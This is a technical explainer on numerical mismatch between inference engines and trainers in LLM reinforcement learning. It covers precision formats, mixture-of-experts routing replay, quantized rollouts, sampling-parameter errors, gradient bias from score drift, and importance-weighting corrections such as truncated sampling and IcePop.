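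Raising the precision of only one program can help too. A BF16 trainer was stable when the engine used FP32, but generation became nearly three times slower. The developers of the MiniMax-M1 model introduced a partial measure that needs less computation, which is to compute only the output layer in FP32. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) credits this with reducing instability, but Qi and colleagues cite later work in which it did not prevent collapse. That is unsurprising, because errors from all the earlier layers enter the calculation before it reaches the output layer.

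Later tests of FP16 gave mixed results. Hugging Face trained Qwen3-0.6B for about 100 steps with more reward for shorter responses, a task simple enough that any working setup should succeed quickly.

| Trainer's stored weights | Trainer's arithmetic | Engine | Learning rate | Converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | BF16 | BF16 | $10^{-6}$ | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | $10^{-6}$ | No |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | $10^{-5}$ | Yes |
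| FP32 | FP32 | FP32 | $10^{-6}$ | Yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | $10^{-6}$ | No |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | $10^{-5}$ | Yes |
| FP16 | FP16 | FP16 | $10^{-6}$ | Yes |

Training worked with FP16, and also with BF16 arithmetic in both programs when the trainer stored its weights in FP32. At the lower learning rate, making only the trainer more precise hurt training because it increased the trainer's mismatch with the engine. Hugging Face concludes that training failed exactly when the two programs used different precisions and the learning rate was too low to overcome the difference. The fifth row does not fit this conclusion, because training failed even though both programs used BF16. A more likely explanation is that BF16 storage loses small updates. For example, adding 0.000001 to a BF16 weight of 1 leaves it at 1, no matter how many times the optimizer repeats the addition.

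The software company Unsloth reports in *FP16 vs BF16 for RL* that FP16 was more stable than BF16 and had much smaller gradients. In contrast, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *QaRL* that storing the main copy of the weights in FP16 produced invalid gradients despite loss scaling, while BF16 did not. Their engine used low-precision weights, so the result may not carry over to ordinary FP16 training, but it shows that FP16's limited range can cause problems in practice. Qi and colleagues had also warned that overflow might cause difficulties in very large models.

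Qi and colleagues call BF16's low precision the root cause of the mismatch. That seems too strong, because Xin and colleagues later used the same BF16 recipe but made the two programs' arithmetic identical, and training stayed stable for 600 steps while the standard setup collapsed. BF16 magnifies differences between kernels, but it causes no mismatch when there are no such differences. FP16 is therefore an easy way to shrink the mismatch when the kernels differ and the model's values fit its range. DeepSeek-V4's developers instead made the two programs' results match bit for bit.

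### When the programs choose different experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding can change which parts of the model run. At each mixture-of-experts layer, a *router* scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied for the last of these places, a tiny numerical difference can change which one is selected, and the layer then computes a different function of its input.

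Ma and colleagues generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang and passed the same tokens through the trainer Megatron. About 10% of routing decisions differed between the two programs, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The divergence between the programs' probabilities was 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, which has no experts. Tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in Qwen3-30B-A3B as in Qwen3-8B.

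*Rollout routing replay*, the remedy Ma and colleagues propose, records the engine's choice of experts and makes the trainer use it. Let $I_i^{\mathrm{infer}}$ be 1 if the engine chose expert $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $s_i^{\mathrm{train}}$ be the trainer's own score for that expert. The trainer weights the output of expert $i$ by

$$g_i=\frac{I_i^{\mathrm{infer}}\exp(s_i^{\mathrm{train}})}{\sum_j I_j^{\mathrm{infer}}\exp(s_j^{\mathrm{train}})}.$$

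Suppose a layer uses two of three experts. The engine scores them 2.000, 1.001 and 1.000, so it chooses the first and second. The trainer scores them 2.000, 1.000 and 1.001, so it would choose the first and third. With replay, the trainer uses the first and second but computes their weights, 0.73 and 0.27, from its own scores, so the router still receives a gradient.

Replay cut the divergence to 0.00075, close to the level of the model without experts, and made tokens with large gaps about ten times rarer. Some divergence remains because the experts and all the other layers still round differently in the two programs.

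In runs that started from a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B and made one update per batch, ordinary GRPO collapsed after 60 steps, and its best average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 62.2. With replay, training remained stable for all 180 steps and the best score was 71.8. On software engineering tasks, replay raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 31.8% to 38.6%, and again only the run without replay collapsed. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't reflect any decline after a collapse.

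Replay increased the time per token by only 3.45% and used a few gigabytes of ordinary memory on each machine. An engine can also store the routing choices alongside its cache of earlier turns, so a long agent rollout does not need to recompute them. The method is harder to apply when the weights change mid-response, because different tokens then come from different versions of the router. Even so, production systems have adopted it. *Miles v0.1* includes it together with an option to align the engine and trainer exactly, and Yang and colleagues used it to train their terminal agent.

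### Rollouts in 8 or 4 bits

Some developers deliberately give the engine less precise weights to speed up generation, which takes roughly 70% of the time in reinforcement learning according to Gu and colleagues. They store each weight in 8 or 4 bits by dividing it by a scale and rounding the result, which is called *quantization*. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes the integer 2, and the engine calculates with 0.2. If the trainer still uses 0.234, the two programs start from the same weights but in effect run different models, even if they add numbers in the same order.

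QaRL makes the trainer use the rounded weights too. The trainer keeps a BF16 copy of every weight so that small updates can accumulate. At each step, it does the following:

1. It quantizes the BF16 weights and computes token probabilities with the same low-precision multiplication as the engine.
2. It computes gradients in higher precision. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere and would block the gradient, so the trainer treats it as if it left the weights unchanged.
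3. It updates the BF16 copy, quantizes the result and sends those low-precision weights to the engine.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, QaRL reached an average mathematics score of 51.2, compared with 52.1 for training entirely in BF16 and 45.7 for quantizing only the engine. QaRL was 1.3 times as fast as BF16 training. Gu and colleagues also introduced an objective that drops whole responses with extreme probability ratios, so the matched arithmetic may not account for all of the 5.5-point gain over quantizing only the engine.

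They estimate that making the two programs agree bit for bit would make the work take about twice as long on average, so they correct the remaining mismatch by reweighting instead. Detent's results suggest that the slowdown can now be smaller, but Xin and colleagues measured it with 16-bit weights.

Low precision can also make results depend on the batch again. Some 8-bit systems quantize the values passed between layers using a single scale, which depends on the largest value in the batch. An unusually large value in one request then changes how the numbers in every request are rounded. Xin and colleagues therefore recommend either a separate scale for each token or a scale fixed in advance.

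### When the engine reports the wrong distribution

All of these causes make the two engines compute different probabilities. A mismatch can also arise when an engine computes the right probabilities, samples from a modified version of them, and reports the unmodified ones.

The most common modification is *temperature*. The engine divides every logit by a number $T$ before converting them to probabilities:

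$$q(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u\exp(z_u/T)}.$$

Temperatures below 1 favour tokens that are already likely. Suppose two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at $T=1$. At $T=0.6$, the engine samples them with probabilities of 0.91 and 0.09. If it draws the second token but records 0.20, the recorded probability is 2.2 times the one used for sampling.

Comparing the engine with the trainer will not reveal this error if the trainer also ignores temperature. The trainer then computes 0.20 too, so the mismatch ratio is exactly 1 and the measured divergence is zero, although the correct ratio is $0.20/0.09\approx2.2$. Even bitwise agreement is therefore reassuring only if the recorded numbers describe the distribution that the engine sampled from.

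*Processed log-probabilities* are those an engine reports after applying temperature, top-p and any other adjustments. Returning them makes the recorded probabilities match the distribution the tokens were sampled from, but the trainer's calculation still depends on which policy is being trained. If that policy is the model at $T=0.6$, the trainer should divide its logits by 0.6, and the two programs agree again apart from rounding. If it is the model at $T=1$, the trainer should leave its logits unchanged and treat the ratio of 2.2 as a real difference between the two distributions.

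Top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens, is harder to match. In the earlier example, it raised a token's probability from 0.60 to 0.67. A trainer that uses the whole vocabulary still computes 0.60, so the ratio is 0.90 even if the logits match exactly. The trainer could apply top-p itself, but small numerical differences might make it discard the last token that the engine kept. If the engine sampled that token, the trainer would assign it a probability of zero. Recording the set of tokens the engine kept and reusing it in the trainer would avoid this, just as routing replay reuses the choice of experts.

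Sampling at a temperature of 1 without top-p is simpler, and Qi and colleagues did this so that they could compare the two programs directly. The recommended settings for ordinary use of the same model are a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. A developer who copied those settings into training without also changing what the engine reports and what the trainer computes would introduce both errors.

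The sampling step can also depend on the batch. Xin and colleagues fixed the random seed in SGLang's batch-invariant mode and found that rollouts were unchanged as long as every request in the batch used plain temperature sampling. When one other request used top-p or always took the most likely token, the rollouts changed in all 20 tests. Detent therefore rejects any request during reinforcement learning that doesn't use seeded temperature sampling.

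## How the numerical mismatch biases the gradient

Rounding makes some of the trainer's probabilities slightly higher than the engine's and others slightly lower. These errors do not fully cancel over many tokens, because the engine samples the training tokens from its own probabilities. They therefore bias the gradient as well as adding noise. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) splits the average update into a part that depends on which tokens earned the reward and a part that does not.

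### Splitting the update at one position

Consider one position in a rollout and hold everything before it (the *prefix*) fixed. Let $p_v$ be the trainer's probability for token $v$ and $q_v$ the engine's, at the same weights. The *score* $s_v=\nabla_\theta\log p_v$ is the direction that makes $v$ more likely. The engine draws the token, so the average update is $\mathbb{E}_q[A\,s]$, where $A$ is the advantage. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, so

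$$\mathbb{E}_q[A\,s]=\mathbb{E}_q[A]\,\bar s+\mathrm{Cov}_q(A,s),\qquad \bar s=\sum_v q_v s_v.$$

The covariance is the learning signal. It favours tokens that lead to higher advantages than the alternatives at the same position. The first term is the *score drift*, which depends on the advantages only through their mean. If the two programs agree, $\bar s$ is zero and so is the drift, whatever the advantages are. Otherwise,

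$$\bar s=\sum_v(q_v-p_v)\,s_v=-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and the gradient treats $q$ as fixed. Li and colleagues therefore describe the drift as a gradient step on this divergence, with the expected advantage as the step size. Where the expected advantage is positive, the step pulls the trainer towards the engine's distribution, as if the model were learning to imitate the engine. Where it is negative, the step pushes the trainer away.

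### A two-token example

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The trainer gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, the engine gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, and both tokens have an advantage of 1. Since neither token is better, the average update should be zero. The gradient of $\log p_A$ with respect to A's logit is $1-0.5=0.5$, and that of $\log p_B$ is $-0.5$. The engine samples A more often, so the average gradient on A's logit is

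$$0.6\times0.5+0.4\times(-0.5)=0.1.$$

If both advantages were −1, the error would be −0.1. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that, with a constant reward $R$, the error on the logit of token $v$ is $R\,(q_v-p_v)$.

Exact importance weights remove the error. They multiply A's contribution by 0.5/0.6 and B's by 0.5/0.4, which gives

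$$0.6\times\frac{0.5}{0.6}\times0.5+0.4\times\frac{0.5}{0.4}\times(-0.5)=0.25-0.25=0.$$

The drift remains when one token is better. The table shows the average gradient on A's logit for three sets of rewards.

| Reward for A, B | Without mismatch | With mismatch | Drift part | Covariance part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 0, 1 | −0.25 | −0.20 | 0.04 | −0.24 |

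The update reinforces A too strongly when A is right and discourages it too weakly when A is wrong. The covariance also shrinks slightly in magnitude, from 0.25 to 0.24, because the average now uses the engine's probabilities.

Ordinary rounding produces gaps much smaller than 0.1 at most positions, but it has the most effect where the model is undecided. Yu, Zhao and colleagues measured the difference between the two programs' log-odds for each sampled token, and found that the spread of this difference changed by less than a factor of two from the model's most confident tokens to its least confident. In the example, the two programs' log-odds for A differ by 0.41. If A's probability were 0.99, the same difference would make the drift about thirty times smaller.

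### Why subtracting the average reward is not enough

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the advantages for each question sum to zero. This makes the drift smaller, but Marek and Ryabinin point out that the expected advantage at a particular prefix is usually not zero. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are right, but 80% are right after a good first step. The expected advantage after that step is 0.3, and with the two-token probabilities above, the drift on A's logit is 0.03. After an arithmetic slip, only 10% are right, so the expected advantage is −0.4 and the drift is −0.04. Both drifts occur even if A and B are synonyms and choosing between them doesn't affect the answer. A baseline equal to the expected reward at each prefix would remove them on average, but GRPO uses one baseline for the whole response.

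Marek and Ryabinin tested the idea by adding a fixed offset to the engine's copy of the weights while training Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0 and most stable when they centred the rewards within each group. Without a mismatch, subtracting a constant from every reward would not change the direction of the average update, so the drift is a natural explanation for the difference. When they trained on data from a sampler that never changed, rewards of 1 and 0 were the only stable choice. This suggests that imitating a fixed distribution is harmless, and that the instability arises when the engine receives the trainer's new weights after every step.

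Li and colleagues estimated how much of the harm comes from the drift by training Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown for 40 steps. Ordinary policy-gradient training reached 46.5% accuracy when the engine used BF16, but only 26.4% when it used 8-bit numbers. Subtracting the drift alone brought the 8-bit run back to 46.5%. Over a long response, the gaps in log-probability added up to 8.9, so the two programs' probabilities for the whole response differed by a factor of about 7,000. Yet after subtracting the drift, Li and colleagues could not distinguish the remaining bias from ordinary gradient noise. The drift did nearly all the harm in this setting, though the model was small and the runs were short.

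In principle, other errors remain, because the engine also determines which prefixes the trainer sees and how each response continues after a given token. Yu, Zhao and colleagues note that a per-token weight corrects the choice of the next token but not how often the engine reaches the prefix.

### The one-sided error in the recorded probabilities

The engine tends to sample tokens that it rates more highly than the trainer does. On sampled tokens, the trainer's log-probability is therefore lower than the engine's on average. In the two-token example, the average difference is

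$$0.6\log\frac{0.5}{0.6}+0.4\log\frac{0.5}{0.4}\approx-0.020,$$

while the average absolute difference is 0.199. About a tenth of the gap is one-sided.

*Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar proportion, 7–10%, during normal training of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The one-sided part has the same sign at every token, so it adds up over a response while the rest partly cancels. Over long responses, the median total gap was three times as large in recorded rollouts as when the programs only scored existing text, whose tokens neither program had sampled.

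At equal levels of uncertainty, the median gap between the probabilities computed by the generation and training programs was 65–96% of the median change from one optimizer step. The probability ratio in PPO and GRPO is supposed to measure that change, so a mismatch of this size can easily distort the ratio.

### Recomputing the old probability or taking it from the engine

A framework can take the denominator of GRPO's ratio from the trainer (recomputation) or from the engine's record (bypass):

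$$\rho^{\mathrm{recompute}}=\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{train}}_{\theta}}{\pi^{\mathrm{train}}_{\mathrm{old}}},\qquad
\rho^{\mathrm{bypass}}=\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{train}}_{\theta}}{\pi^{\mathrm{infer}}_{\mathrm{old}}}.$$

With recomputation, every ratio on a fresh batch is 1, so the average gradient in the two-token example is still 0.1. The clip limits how far the trainer moves from its own earlier probabilities, but the formula doesn't account for the engine sampling A more often. In Li and colleagues' experiment with an 8-bit engine, PPO with a recomputed denominator reached 26.2% accuracy, about the same as the uncorrected policy gradient.

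With bypass, the ratios at the first step are 0.83 for A and 1.25 for B. These are the exact importance weights, so the average gradient would be zero without clipping. But if the advantage is 1 and the clipping limit is 1.2, B drops out of the gradient. Only A contributes, and the average gradient becomes

$$0.6\times\frac{0.5}{0.6}\times0.5=0.25,$$

which is worse than the 0.1 from recomputation. If the advantage is −1, the clip removes only ratios below 0.8, both tokens stay and the average is zero. The error from clipping therefore depends on the sign of the advantage. Most real tokens have ratios much closer to 1 on a fresh batch, so this affects mainly the few with large gaps.

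Even without clipping, bypass improves the probabilities that the trainer computes. It does not guarantee that the engine's probabilities improve by the same amount.

### A control with no mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* tests whether mismatch alone can make training fail by comparing ordinary training, which generates rollouts with vLLM, to a control that has no mismatch. The control generates rollouts with VeXact, an engine that uses the trainer's model code and kernels and always adds numbers in the same order. Its log-probabilities for sampled tokens match the trainer's bit for bit.

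The first experiments used REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that makes one update per batch and has no ratio or clip. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on competition mathematics with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. The run with vLLM improved at first but got worse after step 280, while the run with VeXact kept improving.

| Average reward | vLLM before the decline | vLLM after the decline | VeXact |
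|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 0.574 | 0.255 | 0.753 |
| Validation on AIME 2024 | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.534 |

The difference between 0.534 and 0.067 is far too large to be explained by the contest's small number of problems. But it compares a healthy model with one that has collapsed, so it shows how much the collapse lowered the score, and little can be inferred from it about how much the mismatch slows learning before then. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which has no experts, was also much less stable with vLLM than with VeXact, so different choices of experts can't be the only cause of the instability.

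The GRPO experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B on the 1,460 solvable problems that Qi and colleagues had selected, with eight responses per question and four updates per batch. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputation, it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped again after about step 1,610 and was close to zero by step 1,665. With vLLM and bypass, it declined only once, to about 0.4.

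### What the failing runs looked like from inside

The usual warning signs came late or not at all. With recomputation, the reward fell well before the gradient norm spiked, and with bypass it fell without a comparable spike in the loss. Developers also watch estimates of the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that generated the batch. Two common estimators, computed from the ratio $\rho$, are

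$$K_1=-\log\rho,\qquad K_3=(\rho-1)-\log\rho.$$

Under recomputation, both KL estimates stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. This is expected, because both probabilities in the ratio come from the trainer. In the bypass run, both estimates rose noticeably. In the two-token example, recomputation makes both estimates exactly zero on a fresh batch, while bypass gives an average of 0.020 for each. A flat KL curve is therefore reassuring only if the ratio's denominator comes from the engine.

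*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* also reports a distortion that depends on the sign of the advantage. For each token that was not clipped, it calculates

$$C(\rho)=-(\rho-1)A,$$

which has the same gradient as the usual loss but is zero when $\rho=1$. With VeXact, the result is the same for both denominators. With vLLM, the contributions stay near zero when the denominator comes from the engine. When it comes from the trainer, they separate by the sign of the advantage, and tokens with negative advantages have the larger positive shift. For these tokens, a positive $C$ means that $\rho$ is above 1, so the trainer has made them more likely even though the advantage favours making them less likely. Random errors unrelated to the advantage would not produce this separation. However, the experiment did not measure the drift itself, so the drift may not be the whole explanation.

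A further test checked whether updates moved tokens' log-probabilities in the intended direction by recomputing them for past rollouts after the update. Over the first ten steps of training Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, the log-probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved against the sign of their advantage with vLLM, compared with none with VeXact.

The 17.3% is plausible if the gap between the programs is nearly as large as the change from one optimizer step, as Zhu and colleagues found on a larger model. The figure of zero is harder to understand. A right answer and a wrong answer to the same question can begin with the same token, and that token's probability cannot rise for one and fall for the other, because both have the same prefix. The test presumably excludes such cases or counts them differently. It also counts small and large reversals equally, so the 17.3% does not measure the share of the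 learning signal that was lost.

### The deployment gap

An unbiased gradient for the trainer still improves the trainer's version of the policy, while users receive responses from an inference engine. Qi and colleagues call the resulting problem the *deployment gap*. The weights that earn the highest expected reward under the trainer's arithmetic need not be the best ones under the engine's:

$$\arg\max_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{infer}}}[R(x,y)]\neq\arg\max_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{train}}}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{in general.}$$

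Suppose the reward is highest when a particular weight is 0.24, and the engine rounds that weight to the nearest tenth. An update from 0.21 to 0.26 improves the trainer's policy, because the weight's error falls from 0.03 to 0.02. But the same update makes the deployed policy worse, because the engine's rounded weight goes from 0.2 to 0.3 and its error grows from 0.04 to 0.06.

Importance weights do not solve this problem, because they turn the engine's samples into an estimate of the trainer's gradient. The covariance term can be closer to the gradient needed for deployment. If the engine's logits equal the trainer's plus an offset that does not depend on the model's weights, then $s_v-\bar s$ is exactly the gradient of $\log q_v$, and the covariance is the policy gradient for the engine's policy. In the two-token example, this gradient is the 0.24 in the table, whereas exact importance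 weights give the trainer's 0.25. Real offsets depend on the model's weights, as the rounding example shows, so the covariance is only approximately the engine's policy gradient.

*The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* separates the improvement of the deployed policy into three parts. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected reward of the trainer's policy $\pi$ and $J(\mu)$ that of the engine's policy $\mu$, before and after update $k$:

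$$J(\mu_{k+1})-J(\mu_k)=\big[J(\mu_{k+1})-J(\pi_{k+1})\big]+\big[J(\pi_{k+1})-J(\pi_k)\big]+\big[J(\pi_k)-J(\mu_k)\big].$$

The middle bracket is the trainer's improvement. The other two cancel if the engine's reward is below the trainer's by the same amount before and after the update, so a constant gap does not affect progress. An update makes the deployed model worse only if the gap widens by more than the trainer improves. GRPO adds a smaller inconsistency because it calculates advantages from the engine's rollouts but uses them to improve the trainer's policy.

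The evidence that this gap lowers accuracy in practice is indirect. Qi and colleagues cite the fact that the best stable BF16 correction scores lower than FP16. But that correction discards some responses, and they also say that its noisy weights slow learning, so either could explain part of the difference. A more direct test would run the same trained weights under both programs' arithmetic and compare the rewards. The closest result is that Qi and colleagues' starting model was about equally accurate in BF16, FP16 and FP32, which suggests that ordinary rounding alone has very little effect on the accuracy of a model that is working normally.

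The gap may matter more with low-precision engines. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* tests its method in this setting, using 8-bit rollouts from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, but it estimates the gap in reward from token probabilities rather than measuring it directly. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* also attributes the failure of bypass to the deployment gap, arguing that updates fit peculiarities of the trainer's arithmetic that the engine does not share. The clipping error in the two-token example could also explain the failure, and the bypass run does not separate the two causes.

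### How far the results generalize

Training with GRPO was also more stable with VeXact than with vLLM on a second mathematics dataset, on a small Llama 3.2 model and with two other random seeds. Zhu and colleagues then reached a similar result with a different matched system, which avoids additions whose result depends on their order. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with vLLM and the trainer Megatron. With the unmodified programs, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 34.3% to 2.2% by step 300, while the matched run kept improving.

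Qi and colleagues tested more models in both BF16 and FP16, which reduces the mismatch but does not eliminate it. In BF16, the Llama-based OctoThinker-3B became unstable after about 150 steps, and a Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B model with a LoRA adapter collapsed after roughly 600. Both remained stable in FP16.

Not every mismatch ruins training. Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base for 800 steps with an 8-bit engine and no correction, and training stayed stable. It collapsed only when they stored the engine's attention cache in 4 bits. In the VeXact experiment, by contrast, a model of the same size failed after 280 steps with an ordinary BF16 engine. Differences in setup may explain this. Marek and Ryabinin limited responses to 1,024 tokens, a twentieth of the VeXact limit, and used smaller batches and a different optimizer. They suggest that a mild mismatch needs more steps to do visible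 damage, in which case a stable short run is weak evidence that a longer one would also be stable.

How much mismatch makes training fail also depends on the training method. On a 7-billion-parameter model, Yu, Wang and colleagues found that REINFORCE failed at about 12 times the mismatch of an ordinary vLLM engine and GRPO at about 60 times. Their REINFORCE runs used raw rewards of 0 and 1, while GRPO centred the rewards, so the drift should make REINFORCE fail at a smaller mismatch. But the methods also differed in the number of updates per batch, so centring may not account for the whole difference.

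*On-policy distillation*, in which a fixed teacher model scores every token that a student samples, tolerated more than 200 times the ordinary mismatch. Each token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. As the student approaches the teacher, the advantages and the error both shrink, whereas a constant reward leaves an error of $R\,(q_v-p_v)$ however good the model becomes. Yu, Wang and colleagues also added a constant to every advantage, which made the drift pull the student towards the engine, as it does with positive rewards. The student ended up slightly closer to the teacher than in the standard run. A pull towards the engine is therefore not always harmful, and its effect depends on whether something else in the objective keeps the model from drifting.

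The main weakness is the narrow range of tasks. All of these experiments used mathematics or number puzzles with automatically checked answers, mostly on Qwen models or their derivatives. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* leaves coding to future work. The closest evidence outside mathematics comes from Ma and colleagues' software-engineering runs, where training collapsed only when the trainer did not reuse the engine's choice of experts. That comparison removed only one source of mismatch in one kind of model, so it supports the same conclusion less directly than a bitwise-matched control would.

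## Correcting the bias by reweighting or discarding tokens

Making the engine and the trainer compute identical probabilities removes this bias at its source, but this requires specialised code and is usually somewhat slower. Many developers keep the faster engine and correct the update instead. They can weight each token or response, drop those whose probabilities differ most between the two programs, or subtract the score drift. For a sampled token, let $p$ be the trainer's probability and $q$ the engine's at the same weights, and let $k=p/q$ be the mismatch ratio.

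### Exact weights and their variance

Importance sampling multiplies each response by how much more likely the trainer is to write it than the engine. If $f(y)$ is the gradient contribution of response $y$, then

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{infer}}(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{train}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{infer}}(y)}\,f(y)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{train}}(y)\,f(y).$$

Li and Liu (2025) show in a series of posts on the mismatch that the engine's probabilities cancel in the expected value of the reweighted estimate, so the estimate is unbiased. This requires that the engine can sample every response the trainer could. Top-p sampling violates this condition because it excludes low-probability tokens, and reweighting cannot restore tokens that the engine never draws.

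The weight for a whole response is the product of its tokens' mismatch ratios $k$. Its average is always 1, but its spread grows with the response's length. If the average of $k^2$ is $1+\chi^2$ at every position and the positions are independent, the average squared weight of a response with $T$ tokens is $(1+\chi^2)^T$. With $\chi^2=0.001$, this is 2.7 for 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens, averaging out the noise would take roughly 22,000 times as many responses, because most have weights near zero and a few have very large ones. In October 2025, Li and Liu gave a variance bound of this form, with $\chi^2$ set to its largest value at any position.

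Weighting each token by its own ratio avoids multiplying many ratios together, but a single ratio can still be very large. Yu, Zhao and colleagues measured the ratios in a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning. With exact token weights, their upper bound on the gradient's variance was more than twenty times as large as with no correction.

PPO's clip doesn't solve this problem because it doesn't limit large ratios when the advantage is negative, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. If the engine gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900. A framework that takes the denominator from the engine would then multiply that token's gradient by 900.

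### Capping or dropping single tokens

Truncated importance sampling, which Yao and colleagues proposed in August 2025, caps each token's weight at a constant $C$, often 2. Combined with GRPO, the contribution of a response is

$$\sum_t \min(k_t,C)\cdot\min\left(\rho_t\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\right),$$

where $\rho_t$ compares the trainer's current probability with its own earlier one. The weight handles the mismatch, and the clip handles only the movement of the policy. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, traces this separation to decoupled PPO, an older method for training on data from several policies.

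The two-token example, where the trainer gave A and B a probability of 0.5 each and the engine gave them 0.6 and 0.4, shows why the separation helps. With an advantage of 1 for both tokens, clipping the engine-based ratio at 1.2 left an error of 0.25. With truncated importance sampling, every $\rho_t$ on a fresh batch is 1, so the clip does nothing, and the weights of 0.83 and 1.25 reduce the error to zero. A cap only brings back some drift if it is low enough to take effect. With $C=1.1$, B's weight falls from 1.25 to 1.1 and the error is

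$$0.6\times\frac{0.5}{0.6}\times0.5-0.4\times1.1\times0.5=0.03.$$

IcePop, a method from the developers of the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, drops tokens with extreme ratios instead of capping them:

$$w_t=\begin{cases}k_t & \alpha\le k_t\le\beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*InftyThink+* (2026) uses IcePop to stabilise GRPO, on the reasoning that the gradient from a token with an extreme ratio is mostly noise. A cap of 2 would still give the token with the ratio of 900 twice its normal weight, while IcePop gives it no weight.

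*Every Step Evolves* (2025), the report on Ring-1T, compares several ranges. Training stayed stable with the default of 0.5 to 5 and with 0.4 to 5, but 0.5 to 2 destabilised it immediately. The reason may lie in the average weighted score, which is $\sum_v p_v s_v=0$ with exact weights. Capping at $C$ changes it by $-\sum_{k_v>C}(p_v-Cq_v)\,s_v$, while dropping the same tokens changes it by $-\sum_{k_v>C}p_v s_v$, which removes more from every affected token. Lowering the upper limit from 5 to 2 drops tokens that the trainer considers two to five times as likely as the engine does, which are tokens the engine samples too rarely.

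Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, identify outlier tokens to mask by estimating how much probability has moved, rather than by a ratio. When a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.003, the ratio is 3, but the probability has moved by only 0.002. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves it by 0.19, yet the ratio of 0.81 is within PPO's usual limits.

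### Capping or dropping whole responses

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) argued in September 2025 for working with whole responses. They had trained Qwen3-14B-Base to reason with tools, using 1,024 rollouts per step, and four GRPO runs had collapsed after a stable period as their gradient norms exploded. Runs with a single update per batch failed too, so reusing old data could not be the only cause. (They later revised the post, corrected several derivations and limited its claims to the runs that supported them.)

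The training library verl offers several rules of this kind. Li gives these formulas and typical limits:

| Rule | Weight for every token in the response | Typical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence truncation | $\min(\prod_t k_t,\,C)$ | $C$ from 2 to 10 |
| Sequence rejection | 0 if $\prod_t k_t$ is out of range | 0.5 to 2 |
| Geometric-mean rejection | 0 if $(\prod_t k_t)^{1/T}$ is out of range | 0.999 to 1.001 |

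Truncation uses some signal from every response. Rejection makes sense when a response with an extreme ratio is more likely to be garbage than to be a rare but useful sample.

Both rules that use the full product have a problem that Li calls the *length trap*. If every token has a ratio of 1.001, the product passes 2 after 693 tokens, so a limit of 2 would accept a response of 600 tokens and reject one of 800 with the same mismatch per token. The geometric mean doesn't depend on length in this way and is 1.001 for both responses. But positive and negative log-ratios cancel in the geometric mean, so one token with a log-ratio of 1 and another with −1 look like perfect agreement. The estimator $K_3$, calculated from $k$, doesn't have this problem because it is never negative. It gives 0.72 and 0.37 for those two tokens, and verl can reject responses based on its average.

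The geometric mean of the token ratios is also not a valid importance weight, because it isn't the ratio of the two programs' probabilities for the whole response. Using it to reject responses leaves the bias in the accepted ones, so verl lets developers add token weights.

### Should the weights apply to tokens or responses?

Token weights correct the choice of each token after a given prefix, but not how often that prefix occurs. Suppose responses in the two-token example continue after A or B. The engine writes A first 60% of the time, so 60% of the continuations in the data follow A, compared with 50% under the trainer's policy. Each later token's weight would have to include the first token's ratio to correct this. Token weights also don't correct for the tokens that come afterward, so a token's advantage reflects how well the engine, rather than the trainer's policy, continues from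 it.

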